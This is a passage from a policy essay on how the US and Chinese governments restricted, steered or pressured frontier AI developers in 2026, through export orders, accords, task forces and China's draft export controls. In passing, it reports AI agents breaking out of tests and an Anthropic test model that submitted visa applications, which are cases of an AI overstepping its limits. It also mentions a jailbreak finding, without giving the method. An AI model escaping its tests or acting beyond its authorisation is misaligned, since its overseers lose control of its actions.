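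On 16 June Bloomberg published the contents of Lutnick's letter while Anthropic, Amazon and the government were reviewing the evidence. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic had not mentioned this on 12 June. All eight models Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

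If these results are right, the order denied foreigners very little, because they could get the same help from a Chinese company. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and its results cover only the examples in Amazon's report. Officials who had just heard about the technique could reasonably have worried that it would uncover harder flaws in other code, although that worry would better justify a few days of testing than a worldwide shutdown.

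Legion LegalTech filed the first legal challenge to the order on 23 June. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. The version with fewer safeguards thus returned before Fable, the safer one. This makes sense if the government was concerned about who received the model, since officials could check a short list of organisations but not Fable's users.

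On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that a licence was "no longer required" for Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable returned the next day, and Legion dropped its lawsuit.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic lists four:

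- It will give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with staff to help test both.
- It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

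Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier interrupts harmless users more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic describes the commitments as a mix of earlier work and new proposals, and it is unclear how many the department demanded. No statute obliges the company to keep them, but the department could send another letter at any time, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to comply. Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, though no law requires approval to release a model. On the day the licence requirement ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners should get Mythos 5.

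The June order was a clear case of government control, because the state decided who could use a privately held system. It did not classify Anthropic's knowledge or forbid the company to train new models. The rule on foreign employees came closest to restricting research, because barring foreign staff from a model may remove people who test and improve it, while losing foreign customers reduces sales. Anthropic did not explain in either of its statements how it applied the rule internally. The effect on research over 18 days was probably small, but a permanent rule could have forced the company to reorganise its teams.

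Anthropic was also part of the enabling audience, because the order could not work unless the company complied. It complied the same evening but disputed the evidence, so the state got its exceptional measure without persuading the company that the threat was real.

The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute, but argued that the standard implied by the June order would halt nearly all new releases. That would be true if any narrow jailbreak were enough to halt a release, because no developer claims to be able to prevent all jailbreaks.

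Anthropic has since started drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack would then need, and how easily others could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure. The scale would help officials discuss how serious a jailbreak is, rather than just whether one exists, but developers with models to sell should not be the only ones deciding the scores.

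During the same weeks, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming model GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, whom DW describes as vetted. OpenAI said it didn't think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", which suggests it complied this time. As in the arrangement for Mythos 5, officials would decide who could receive the model, but the request avoided the legal weaknesses of the June order because officials didn't have to cite a statute.

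### Was it retaliation?

Anthropic had publicly opposed the Pentagon before either order. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's senior official for research and engineering, had called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar" with "a god-complex" on social media. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably conclude that personal animosity played a part, although his proposal for a review agency does not depend on that conclusion.

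The California judge ruled that the March exclusion was a punishment for Anthropic's public statements, while the appeals court found "no causal connection" between the two. The timing can't show which court is right, because Anthropic was criticising the Pentagon and refusing its terms during the same weeks. The answer depends on whether a company that refused the terms quietly would also have been excluded.

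If Anthropic had refused quietly, the government might well have imposed only a narrow exclusion, since a commander has an obvious reason not to rely on a model that may refuse an order. But Hegseth also told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, and it is hard to see which military system this would have protected. Using Claude to write advertisements, for example, does not make a contractor's weapons depend on it. The instruction looks punitive, whether it was a response to the criticism or the refusal. The government's continued use of ClaudeGov also suggests that officials did not think the danger was urgent.

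The evidence of retaliation is weaker for June. The concern began with a report from Amazon, a Glasswing partner and major investor in Anthropic, and the Commerce Department, rather than the Pentagon, acted on it. The White House asked OpenAI for similar limits at about the same time. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, though a company hoping for a quick reversal would be unlikely to accuse the government of bad faith. OpenAI received gentler treatment. This may have been favouritism, but Fable was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not, and it is much easier to delay a model before its release than after.

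The motive affects what these episodes show about the conditions for restriction. If the Pentagon wanted to punish Anthropic, it would have had no reason to exclude another company with an equally capable model, and the March exclusion is weak evidence of how the government regards frontier AI in general. In June officials acted because a capability in two companies' models worried them, so the licence requirement is better evidence that they had begun to treat such models as a security problem.

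### Voluntary oversight

Ten days before the June order, the president had issued a gentler executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It relied on developers to voluntarily give the government access to new models before release, and set up a clearinghouse for agencies to share information about software vulnerabilities. In the weeks before Fable's launch, Anthropic had already let the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spend thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. The government still suspended Fable three days after its release, so this cooperation gave the company little protection.

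In August the White House worked with developers on an evaluation framework that it did not publish. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) calls the safety measures secret and reports that lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". Keeping a test secret can be justified, because developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen. But if officials also keep the consequences of failing secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government is only measuring models or deciding which ones may be sold. The government was keeping its own procedure secret, which is different from classifying a developer's research.

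Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the public White House accord of 29 September after a summer in which AI agents broke out of several tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

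Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set the deadlines listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for ensuring that its models don't access computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for internal controls, and an independent committee of its board should have met to review compliance.

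A company can keep all the promises in the accord and still train, publish and sell as it likes. But auditors could make later restrictions easier, because with access to their findings the government would depend less on reports from competitors than it did in June.

In early October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI) and put it under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it would consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, as well as AI companies. Emil Michael, one of the other three leaders, is responsible for building a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

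The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) lists the report's three subjects as cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, but the force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

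The Justice Department launched its own task force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its job as protecting American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. The task force addresses a problem that Anthropic's cooperation could not solve, a company's inability to keep its technology from a determined thief.

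Neither task force restricts research, but an intelligence chief now leads AI work that a commerce or science official might have led. The companies are to report their failures to a Pentagon official, so people working in national security will be the first to hear about the next alarming jailbreak. On the view that practices as well as speeches can securitise an issue, these appointments matter more than the accord's promises.

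### Nvidia's chief executive

Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, which makes chips for AI, during a scandal in November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later, on 23 November. The *Washington Post* then reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage to bring him back. *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026) quotes a defence official who said the conversations "never happened" and that none of the three officials named in the *Post*'s report had made such a proposal.

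The Act gives the government no clear way to choose a chief executive. One of the newspaper's anonymous sources, an administration official, suggested that the government could instead force Nvidia to move more of its production to military projects, which would reduce its profits. Officials could lawfully have carried out that threat in November only if Congress had extended the Act's main powers beyond 30 September.

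*Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, an Attack of the Fanboy article that relays the newspaper's account in more detail, adds that it is unclear whether anyone passed the threat on to Nvidia. A person familiar with the board's thinking said the board had not felt threatened. Three anonymous sources contradict an official denial, and no order followed that could show who is right.

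Trump said publicly that he had "convinced" the board, so the political pressure is not in dispute. The government influenced who runs a company without needing to own shares in it, and its stated reason was national security. This was neither control nor closure, since nobody lost permission to use, sell or study anything. If officials did discuss the Act, they were considering it for the same purpose as in February, to get a company to do something the Act might not allow them to order.

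### A request to stop research

The most recent reported intervention is the only one aimed at research itself. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies responsible for cyber security announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries that weaken some current encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. A US official said the discovery behind this warning was different from the impractical attack Anthropic had published two days earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

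On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had gone further in private. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the report: weeks earlier, the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter, and neither the NSA nor the companies have confirmed or denied the request. The joint statement supports part of the story by confirming that companies were taking unpublished discoveries to the government.

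If the report is accurate, the NSA asked for closure, because it wanted to stop a line of research except among a few approved people. That request would have gone further than the agency's 1981 request to read academic cryptographers' papers before publication. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Commission's request in the 1960s that four companies stop their private work on centrifuges, but those companies depended on government permits. OpenAI and Anthropic need no permit to study cryptography and could legally refuse. However, Anthropic had already lost two models for 18 days after an order it considered baseless, and both companies had promised to cooperate with the government on safety.

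The request can be consistent with the agencies' public reassurance, because a discovery that poses little threat today may lead to a more dangerous one, and replacing encryption across the government and the economy takes years. A pause would give defenders some of that time, but less if Google, a Chinese developer or a university found the same weaknesses. The report mentions a request to only two companies.

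## How China controls its AI developers

If the reports about the paused cryptography research are right, the NSA had to ask two companies that could legally refuse. Chinese officials rarely depend on a request alone, which is partly why they have not needed to take over a leading AI developer. The Cairo Review calls their approach *state steering*. Private owners keep the company, while the state influences what it does through permits, purchases, party channels and infrastructure.

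### Steering without ownership

| Instrument | What officials can demand | What they can forbid or withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Model registration | Safety tests, information about training data | Release to the Chinese public |
| Data and security reviews | Records, changes in how a company handles data | Sending sensitive data abroad, some foreign listings and takeovers |
| Party organisations | Information, attention to party policy | Nothing formally |
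| Small shareholdings with special rights | A board seat | Decisions subject to a veto |
| Procurement | Approved models, domestic components | Government contracts |
| Compute allocation | Work on national projects | Subsidised computing power, imported chips |
| Partnerships with state enterprises | Models adapted to state industries | Large customers and their data |

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, registers AI models under rules that took effect in August 2023. A developer must pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The assessment covers the training data and whether the model refuses politically forbidden questions. The rules exempt models that a company builds without offering them to the Chinese public, so registration restricts public release but not research.

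Data law affects research more directly. The Data Security Law of 2021 singles out "important data", whose leak could harm national security or the economy, and a more sensitive class called "core data". The regulator can also investigate how a company treats its users' information. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, which relayed an American report, the regulator was checking in September 2026 whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. Claude's answers could serve as training data, so an inquiry about users' data could also disrupt how a company develops its models.

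The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any company with at least three party members. In a state enterprise, this organisation helps decide major questions. In a private firm it has no formal vote, but it lets officials advise the company and learn of its plans early. The state has also bought small stakes that carry special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board.

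The Chinese state uses procurement, computing power and partnerships mostly as incentives for AI developers. The Cairo Review points to the current five-year plan, which provides for government purchases of computing services, model evaluation and a national system for monitoring and allocating computing power. The agency that supervises the central government's companies is pressing them to invest in data centres and work with AI developers. Developers may decline such offers, but American export controls have made good chips scarce, so those that decline give up computing power that is hard to replace.

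Beijing itself has apparently made chips scarcer. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* reports President Trump's claim that it had broadly refused to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 because "they want to develop their own". Trump had approved the sales, so he is not a neutral witness. But the policy he describes would help Chinese chip makers, and it would mean that Beijing is willing to slow its own AI developers for a few years to become less dependent on American hardware. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* puts Chinese chip makers' share of the domestic market for AI accelerators at 41%.

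### Engineers who need permission to travel

China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, executives of state firms and some university researchers. In 2025 officials reportedly advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times in May 2026, describes a stricter rule under which some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval before any trip abroad. Officials base the list on how important they think each person's work is, so a junior engineer with a rare skill could be on it.

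In late September Bloomberg reported that the rule now also covered the spouses and children of some executives at AI and chip companies, even for short trips. Its sources expected the list to grow. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions in May, so the number of people affected is unknown.

Of all the Chinese measures, the travel restrictions come closest to restricting algorithmic insights, because they target the people who have those insights. They may be partly self-defeating, since an ambitious student who expects to lose the right to travel after joining a leading laboratory has a reason to emigrate first. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that China had done a "very good job" of attracting its talent home, but that these returns might now be "one way journeys".

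### The purchase of Manus

Manus makes an *AI agent*, a system that carries out tasks such as web research with little supervision. Its founders started in China and moved the headquarters to Singapore in July 2025. In December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for about $2 billion.

China's Commerce Ministry intervened in January 2026 to determine whether Meta's purchase of Manus counted as an export of controlled technology, according to the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun's *메타, 마누스 인수 최종 무산···중국 ‘AI 기술 유출 우려’에 끝내 제동*. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning body, prohibited the purchase after a foreign investment security review and ordered the parties to withdraw. The Financial Times had already reported that two Manus co-founders could not leave China.

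Meta and Manus complied. In August, CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* reported that Manus would separate from Meta and delete some of the data its users had created since the sale. By early September the founders were running it again as an independent company. The company's ownership was still unsettled, and China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions talks that could make the Chinese company Tencent its largest shareholder.

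Beijing thus undid an American buyer's purchase of a company based in Singapore. Manus had moved its headquarters, but its founders were Chinese citizens and its technology was first developed in China. If the travel ban on the co-founders was real, it gave officials leverage that no investment law provides. The case is also a warning to other Chinese founders, who may now start their companies abroad.

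### A licence for the largest models

Since 2001, China has published a catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. Beijing added some algorithms in 2020, when the first Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok. On 16 October 2026, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

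Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) goes through the draft. The bans cover tools that generate malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, agents built for defence or core government systems, and models trained on core data. Licences would be necessary for tools that find software vulnerabilities, methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips, and the core technology of leading models. A developer would need a licence to export a large model's weights, source code or architecture if the model meets any of three tests:

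- It took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain respects.

The first threshold, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, is the one the Biden administration chose for its own rule on weights, and no Chinese developer has reached it yet. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations by October. The size test matters more, because Chinese developers short of compute build models that use only a small share of their parameters at a time. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, but judging by its name, only 95 billion are active for any one token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so this model would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach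 the first threshold, several times what developers normally use. It still meets the size threshold, as do three other Chinese models by ChinaTalk's count, including Kimi K3.

The ranking test is the vaguest. The ranking can be based on performance, safety, training efficiency or usage, and the draft does not name an organisation to do it. Officials could probably find a ranking that puts any given well-known Chinese model in the top ten.

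Under the draft, installing a restricted model on computers abroad requires a licence, but selling access to it over the internet does not, even when the customers are foreign. The American order of June 2026 did nearly the opposite, cutting foreigners off from models whose weights had not moved. The Chinese approach protects the technology without giving up the revenue, but it would not stop distillation.

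The draft also assumes that a model can retain sensitive training data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that a company could therefore need a licence to send a model's weights abroad even if the data never leaves China. An exception applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the company meets several other requirements, such as preventing the model from reproducing the important data.

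None of these bans and licences is in force yet. The public could comment until 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal. However, since 16 October exporters have had to register any transfer of the listed technologies in advance. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the catalogue. Registration also applies when a foreign company takes control of Chinese technology, so a future deal like the one for Manus would fall under export law as well as investment review.

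The Commerce Ministry called the proposal regular maintenance aimed at no particular country, in answers reprinted by the technology site IT之家. It also said that some of these tools could threaten the security of China and of humanity in the wrong hands, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The second statement is a securitising move, since it presents the proposal as a response to danger. By China's usual standards, the exceptional part of the policy is the registration that began before anyone could comment.

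### Why Beijing allows open weights

ChinaTalk calls openness China's "secret sauce". A company that trails its competitors and is little known abroad can win users by letting them inspect a model, change it and run it on their own machines. It gives up revenue in return for trust and a worldwide reputation. Publishing models also helps China's campaign to spread AI through its industries, since a factory or hospital can adapt a downloaded model without negotiating with its developer.

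American restrictions have made these models more attractive. The Cairo Review argues that after Washington cut off Fable 5, foreign governments and firms could see a new advantage in a model that nobody can withdraw. Beijing also has a diplomatic interest in their adoption. The Commerce Ministry promised easier technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China sponsors.

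Beijing could have restricted open release at any time. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, a July 2026 post from Transpacifica, infers that officials did not consider the risks serious enough to do so. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading too much into Xi Jinping's endorsement of open source in a speech that month. Xi also asked for "security and controllability" in the speech, and Webster thinks the government has yet to decide how to balance that with openness.

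The Commerce Ministry had already met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a July Reuters report in The Straits Times. Participants also discussed punishing technology leaks as national security offences and limiting who could invest in start-ups. The capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos had added to officials' concern.

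The October draft looks lenient towards open release. It does not cover technology that is already public, and publishing a restricted model would qualify for an automatic licence, which the exporter gets by filing. But a developer would apparently still have to file, so officials would know about a release before it happened. They could also later replace the automatic licence with a real review without a new law. The licence covers only restricted technologies, so a developer could not use it to publish something in a banned category. Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is letting the models out for now while making clear that it can stop them.

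Transpacifica suggested watching for two signs: laboratories known for open models keeping their best ones closed, and open models being released with limits the government had required. By mid-November there was some evidence of both, though none of a government order. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model, and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it.

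Alibaba had also kept a top model closed in the spring, which Transpacifica attributed to business strategy. The companies that weakened their models had their own reasons, since researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike had said in October that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Still, a company that expects a ban on exporting attack tools will avoid building them into a product it hopes to publish. Even before any of its prohibitions took effect, the draft may have changed what developers release.

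Beijing is most likely to stop open release if Chinese models take the lead or if someone uses one in a serious attack on China. Openness suits developers that are behind, because it gains them users and they have few methods that their rivals lack. A leader would be giving away its advantage, and training costs are growing. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), and a company that spends enough to train models of that size will want to charge for them. An attack on Chinese networks with a Chinese model would embarrass the officials who had allowed its release.

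### When Beijing would go further

The Cairo Review gives five circumstances in which Beijing would consider harder measures:

1. One laboratory or model becomes strategically indispensable, and the company resists state guidance.
2. A model causes a major incident, such as a serious cyberattack, help with a biological weapon or widespread unrest.
3. There is a war or an acute crisis, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten China's access to compute.
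4. American or allied laboratories cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's.
5. The state loses control of compute because leading laboratories rely on foreign data centres or foreign capital.

The list omits legal authority, presumably because Beijing already has it. Distrust of private companies and expected gain are therefore the general conditions for restriction most likely to decide what China does. Even in these circumstances, according to the essay, officials would probably try tighter licensing, mandatory access and limits on foreign use before seizing anything.

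Beijing took some of those milder steps within months, although none of the five circumstances had clearly occurred. Mythos may have come close to the fourth. On the fifth, Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, but the October draft offers automatic licences to companies that build and run their own data centres overseas, so Beijing evidently tolerates the use of computing power abroad if it is under Chinese control. The list better describes when the state would take direct command of a developer than when it would restrict one.

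Jinghan Zeng, a political scientist, argued in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, scholars and the public. The Copenhagen School did not emphasise this use of security language. Old anxieties about technological backwardness and the party's concern for its own survival make the message persuasive. Zeng also warned that this framing could undermine China's goals for AI.

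Zeng argues that talk of threats gets people to build AI faster, and that a subsidy may follow a speech about national security. On this account, an outside observer who counts such speeches would overestimate how close Beijing is to closing the field. Zeng was writing before ChatGPT and before the state had much frontier research to protect. By 2026 the same language was also being used to justify restrictions. Xi had already connected intellectual property with national security in a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk, which makes it easy to defend a trade secret as a matter of survival.

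### Are the laboratories already nationalised?

Many American analysts think China's private laboratories in effect belong to the state. Their best evidence is the Manus case, in which officials overrode the owners of a company that had left China. Private firms also cannot count on courts to stop the government, and no Chinese AI developer is known to have sued over an order as Anthropic did.

A broad definition of nationalisation would apply to both China and the United States. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) counts equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts, export controls and security vetoes as nationalisation. He concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun, and his examples include OpenAI. If the term covers OpenAI, applying it to DeepSeek does little to distinguish China from the United States.

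Chinese AI companies still seem to have considerable freedom to decide what their laboratories work on and when they release models. They compete for the same customers and have made different choices about open weights under the same government. The Commerce Ministry says it consulted the main companies before publishing the October draft, and the draft's exemptions for hosted access and overseas data centres suit them well.

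The Cairo Review attributes this restraint to the state's dependence on private talent, which a takeover might drive away. Chinese policy documents promise better pay, easier movement between firms and institutes, and support for private companies, which suggests that officials take the risk of losing talent seriously.

The travel rules complicate this argument, because officials responded to their dependence on a few engineers by limiting those engineers' freedom, despite the risk to recruitment. Dependence on talent gives Beijing a good reason to leave the companies in private hands, but also a reason to keep the engineers in the country. The most likely result is that the companies choose their own experiments while the state decides where their staff may travel and who may buy the companies.

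The essay also finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas American agencies use Claude and Anthropic has placed engineers at the NSA. But China is so secretive that a lack of public evidence is only a weak sign that its laboratories aren't deeply involved. Open weights make it an even weaker sign, because the Chinese army can download a model and adapt it without the developer's help or knowledge. This also makes Beijing less likely to need a confrontation like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

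### How each government reads the other

According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts took that confrontation as proof that Washington will not let a company's values limit a strategic technology. They could cite other evidence, including a former NSA director on OpenAI's board and American executives who compare AI to nuclear weapons. Executives may use the comparison to argue for safety rules, but listeners in Beijing may hear military intent if they assume that the companies and the government work together. The essay predicts that Chinese officials will interpret the June order against Fable 5 the same way, although the order's stated purpose was to prevent misuse.

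*中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, a commentary on the Hong Kong news site HK01, treats American chip controls as an attempt to hold back China's development and welcomes the October draft as giving China bargaining power of its own. On this view, the two countries are in a trade conflict rather than an arms race, and each controls what the other needs. This view is less alarming, but it supports the same restrictions.

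Americans can misread Chinese controls just as easily. Travel permits for engineers resemble the rules for nuclear scientists on which they are based, but they also keep engineers from leaving for American companies that offer enormous salaries. Charles Li of TeamT5, a firm that tracks cyber activity in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards its models' cyber abilities as strategic assets. The ban on exporting attack tools is consistent with his account, but equally consistent with the ministry's explanation that the tools would be dangerous in criminals' hands.

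Each government also has some grounds for suspicion. By June there were reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. A Chinese official who believed them would have little reason to accept that the later restrictions on Mythos were only about safety.

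## Events that would lead governments to go further

China and the United States have both left their leading AI developers in private hands. Two forecasts from 2024 disagree about how long the American government will continue to do so.

### Two forecasts from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024, chapter IV, "The Project") that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to pay trillions of dollars for chips and power. He did not insist on public ownership, and suggested that the companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing does or form a joint venture with the government.

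His main reason was security. He thought a company probably could not protect its models against China's full espionage effort without help from the intelligence agencies, constant monitoring of staff and government protection of data centres. He also thought no chief executive should command something comparable to a weapon of mass destruction, and that competing companies would struggle to slow down for safety. He expected the government to act late and then suddenly, as it did in March 2020, when Covid shut down much of the country within weeks.

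Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued later in 2024 that the US government would tighten its control gradually, through soft nationalisation. It listed thirteen groups of measures, from reporting rules to seats on company boards, and expected officials to combine as many as each new concern required. Full takeover would be a last resort, because American policymakers tend to credit private competition with the country's lead, the industry had attracted more than $1 trillion of private money, and laboratories inside companies like Google would be hard to separate from the rest of the business. In the Cairo Review's sequence, the state first demands to see what developers are doing, then requires its permission for some training runs and releases, and then draws the companies into classified work. It would seriously consider ownership only if all these steps failed or there was a crisis.

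So far, events fit gradual control better. The companies still compete, one of them has sued the government, and private investors still pay for the data centres. But the forecast by Convergence Analysis was easy to confirm, because its list covers almost anything a government might do about AI. Aschenbrenner's forecast is easier to prove wrong, and his deadline has not passed. He also points out that the American bomb programme began slowly. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government formed a committee and gave Fermi $6,000, and the full-scale effort started only in December 1941. The task forces of autumn 2026 could be a similar beginning.

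Both forecasts predict more inspections and security clearances, so these would not settle which is right. A merger of rival research teams, or a large appropriation for a single project, would be evidence for Aschenbrenner's forecast.

Six kinds of event could push a government further. The measures in the table are estimates from the record so far.

| Event | Observable sign | Most likely measure |
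|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a cyber, biological or self-improvement threshold | Its developer withholds it or warns officials | Control over who may use it |
| Theft of weights or insights | A conviction, or an official finding that weights are missing | Security requirements and vetting of staff |
| A development the state learns of too late | Officials hear of it from a victim or competitor | Compulsory reporting and inspection |
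| A developer refuses military use | A contract dispute or staff revolt | Exclusion if there is a substitute, compulsion if not |
| A rival's breakthrough | A foreign model takes the lead or enters military service | Tighter chip controls and help for domestic developers |
| A catastrophe | Deaths, or the loss of essential services | Emergency closure of some research |

### Dangerous capabilities

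When a model crosses a capability threshold, a general worry about AI becomes a decision about that model. Developers such as OpenAI already set their own thresholds. OpenAI's safety framework requires stronger controls once a model is capable enough in cyber security, in biology and chemistry, or in improving AI. The Cairo Review argues that a developer that withholds a model because of its capabilities has conceded the central premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch.

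Cyber capabilities have already led the United States to restrict Mythos and Fable briefly. The response was partly different when AI companies reported discoveries about encryption in late 2026. Whatever the NSA asked the companies to do in private, its public guidance told operators of the most sensitive networks to remove unapproved encryption methods. According to Matishak and Martin, it also suggested larger versions of existing methods as a stopgap. If defenders can fix the systems that a capability threatens, the state has less reason to restrict that capability permanently.

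A model that clearly helped novices make a pathogen would probably bring longer restrictions than one that helped them attack software, because defenders can patch software but not the human body. The American ban on funding risky virology hardly covers computational work, so officials would need another way to impose those restrictions.

Self-improvement would be the hardest threshold to see from outside, because a company can use its best model for research without releasing it. Limits on customers would therefore achieve little, and the state would have to supervise the research instead. This makes it the threshold most likely to lead to something like Aschenbrenner's project. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants AI development to slow down, cites growing evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as early as 2027, including a recent report from METR,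 a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

In China, a perceived threat to political security could decide whether the government goes further. Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, wrote in September 2026 that advances in machine learning were "directly threatening our political security", according to Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine*.

### Theft, proven and alleged

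If a rival steals a model's weights, officials have evidence that its developer can't be trusted to guard them. Aschenbrenner complained in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that AI companies compared their security with that of other start-ups when the right comparison was with national defence projects. He worried about algorithmic secrets as well as weights, because the companies were already developing the methods that later models would use.

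After a theft of weights, the state would probably demand better protection of servers. RAND, an American research institute, points out that insights are spread across code, documents, messages and staff, so a theft of insights would give officials more reason to vet employees or restrict whom they may work for.

The clearest proven case is the theft of technical knowledge from Google. In January 2026 a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, according to Mint. The secrets concerned the chips and software in Google's data centres, not a frontier model's weights. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* notes that OpenAI has also reported breaches aimed at details of its models' design, though the company's report doesn't establish that a foreign state was responsible.

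Other accusations are unproven:

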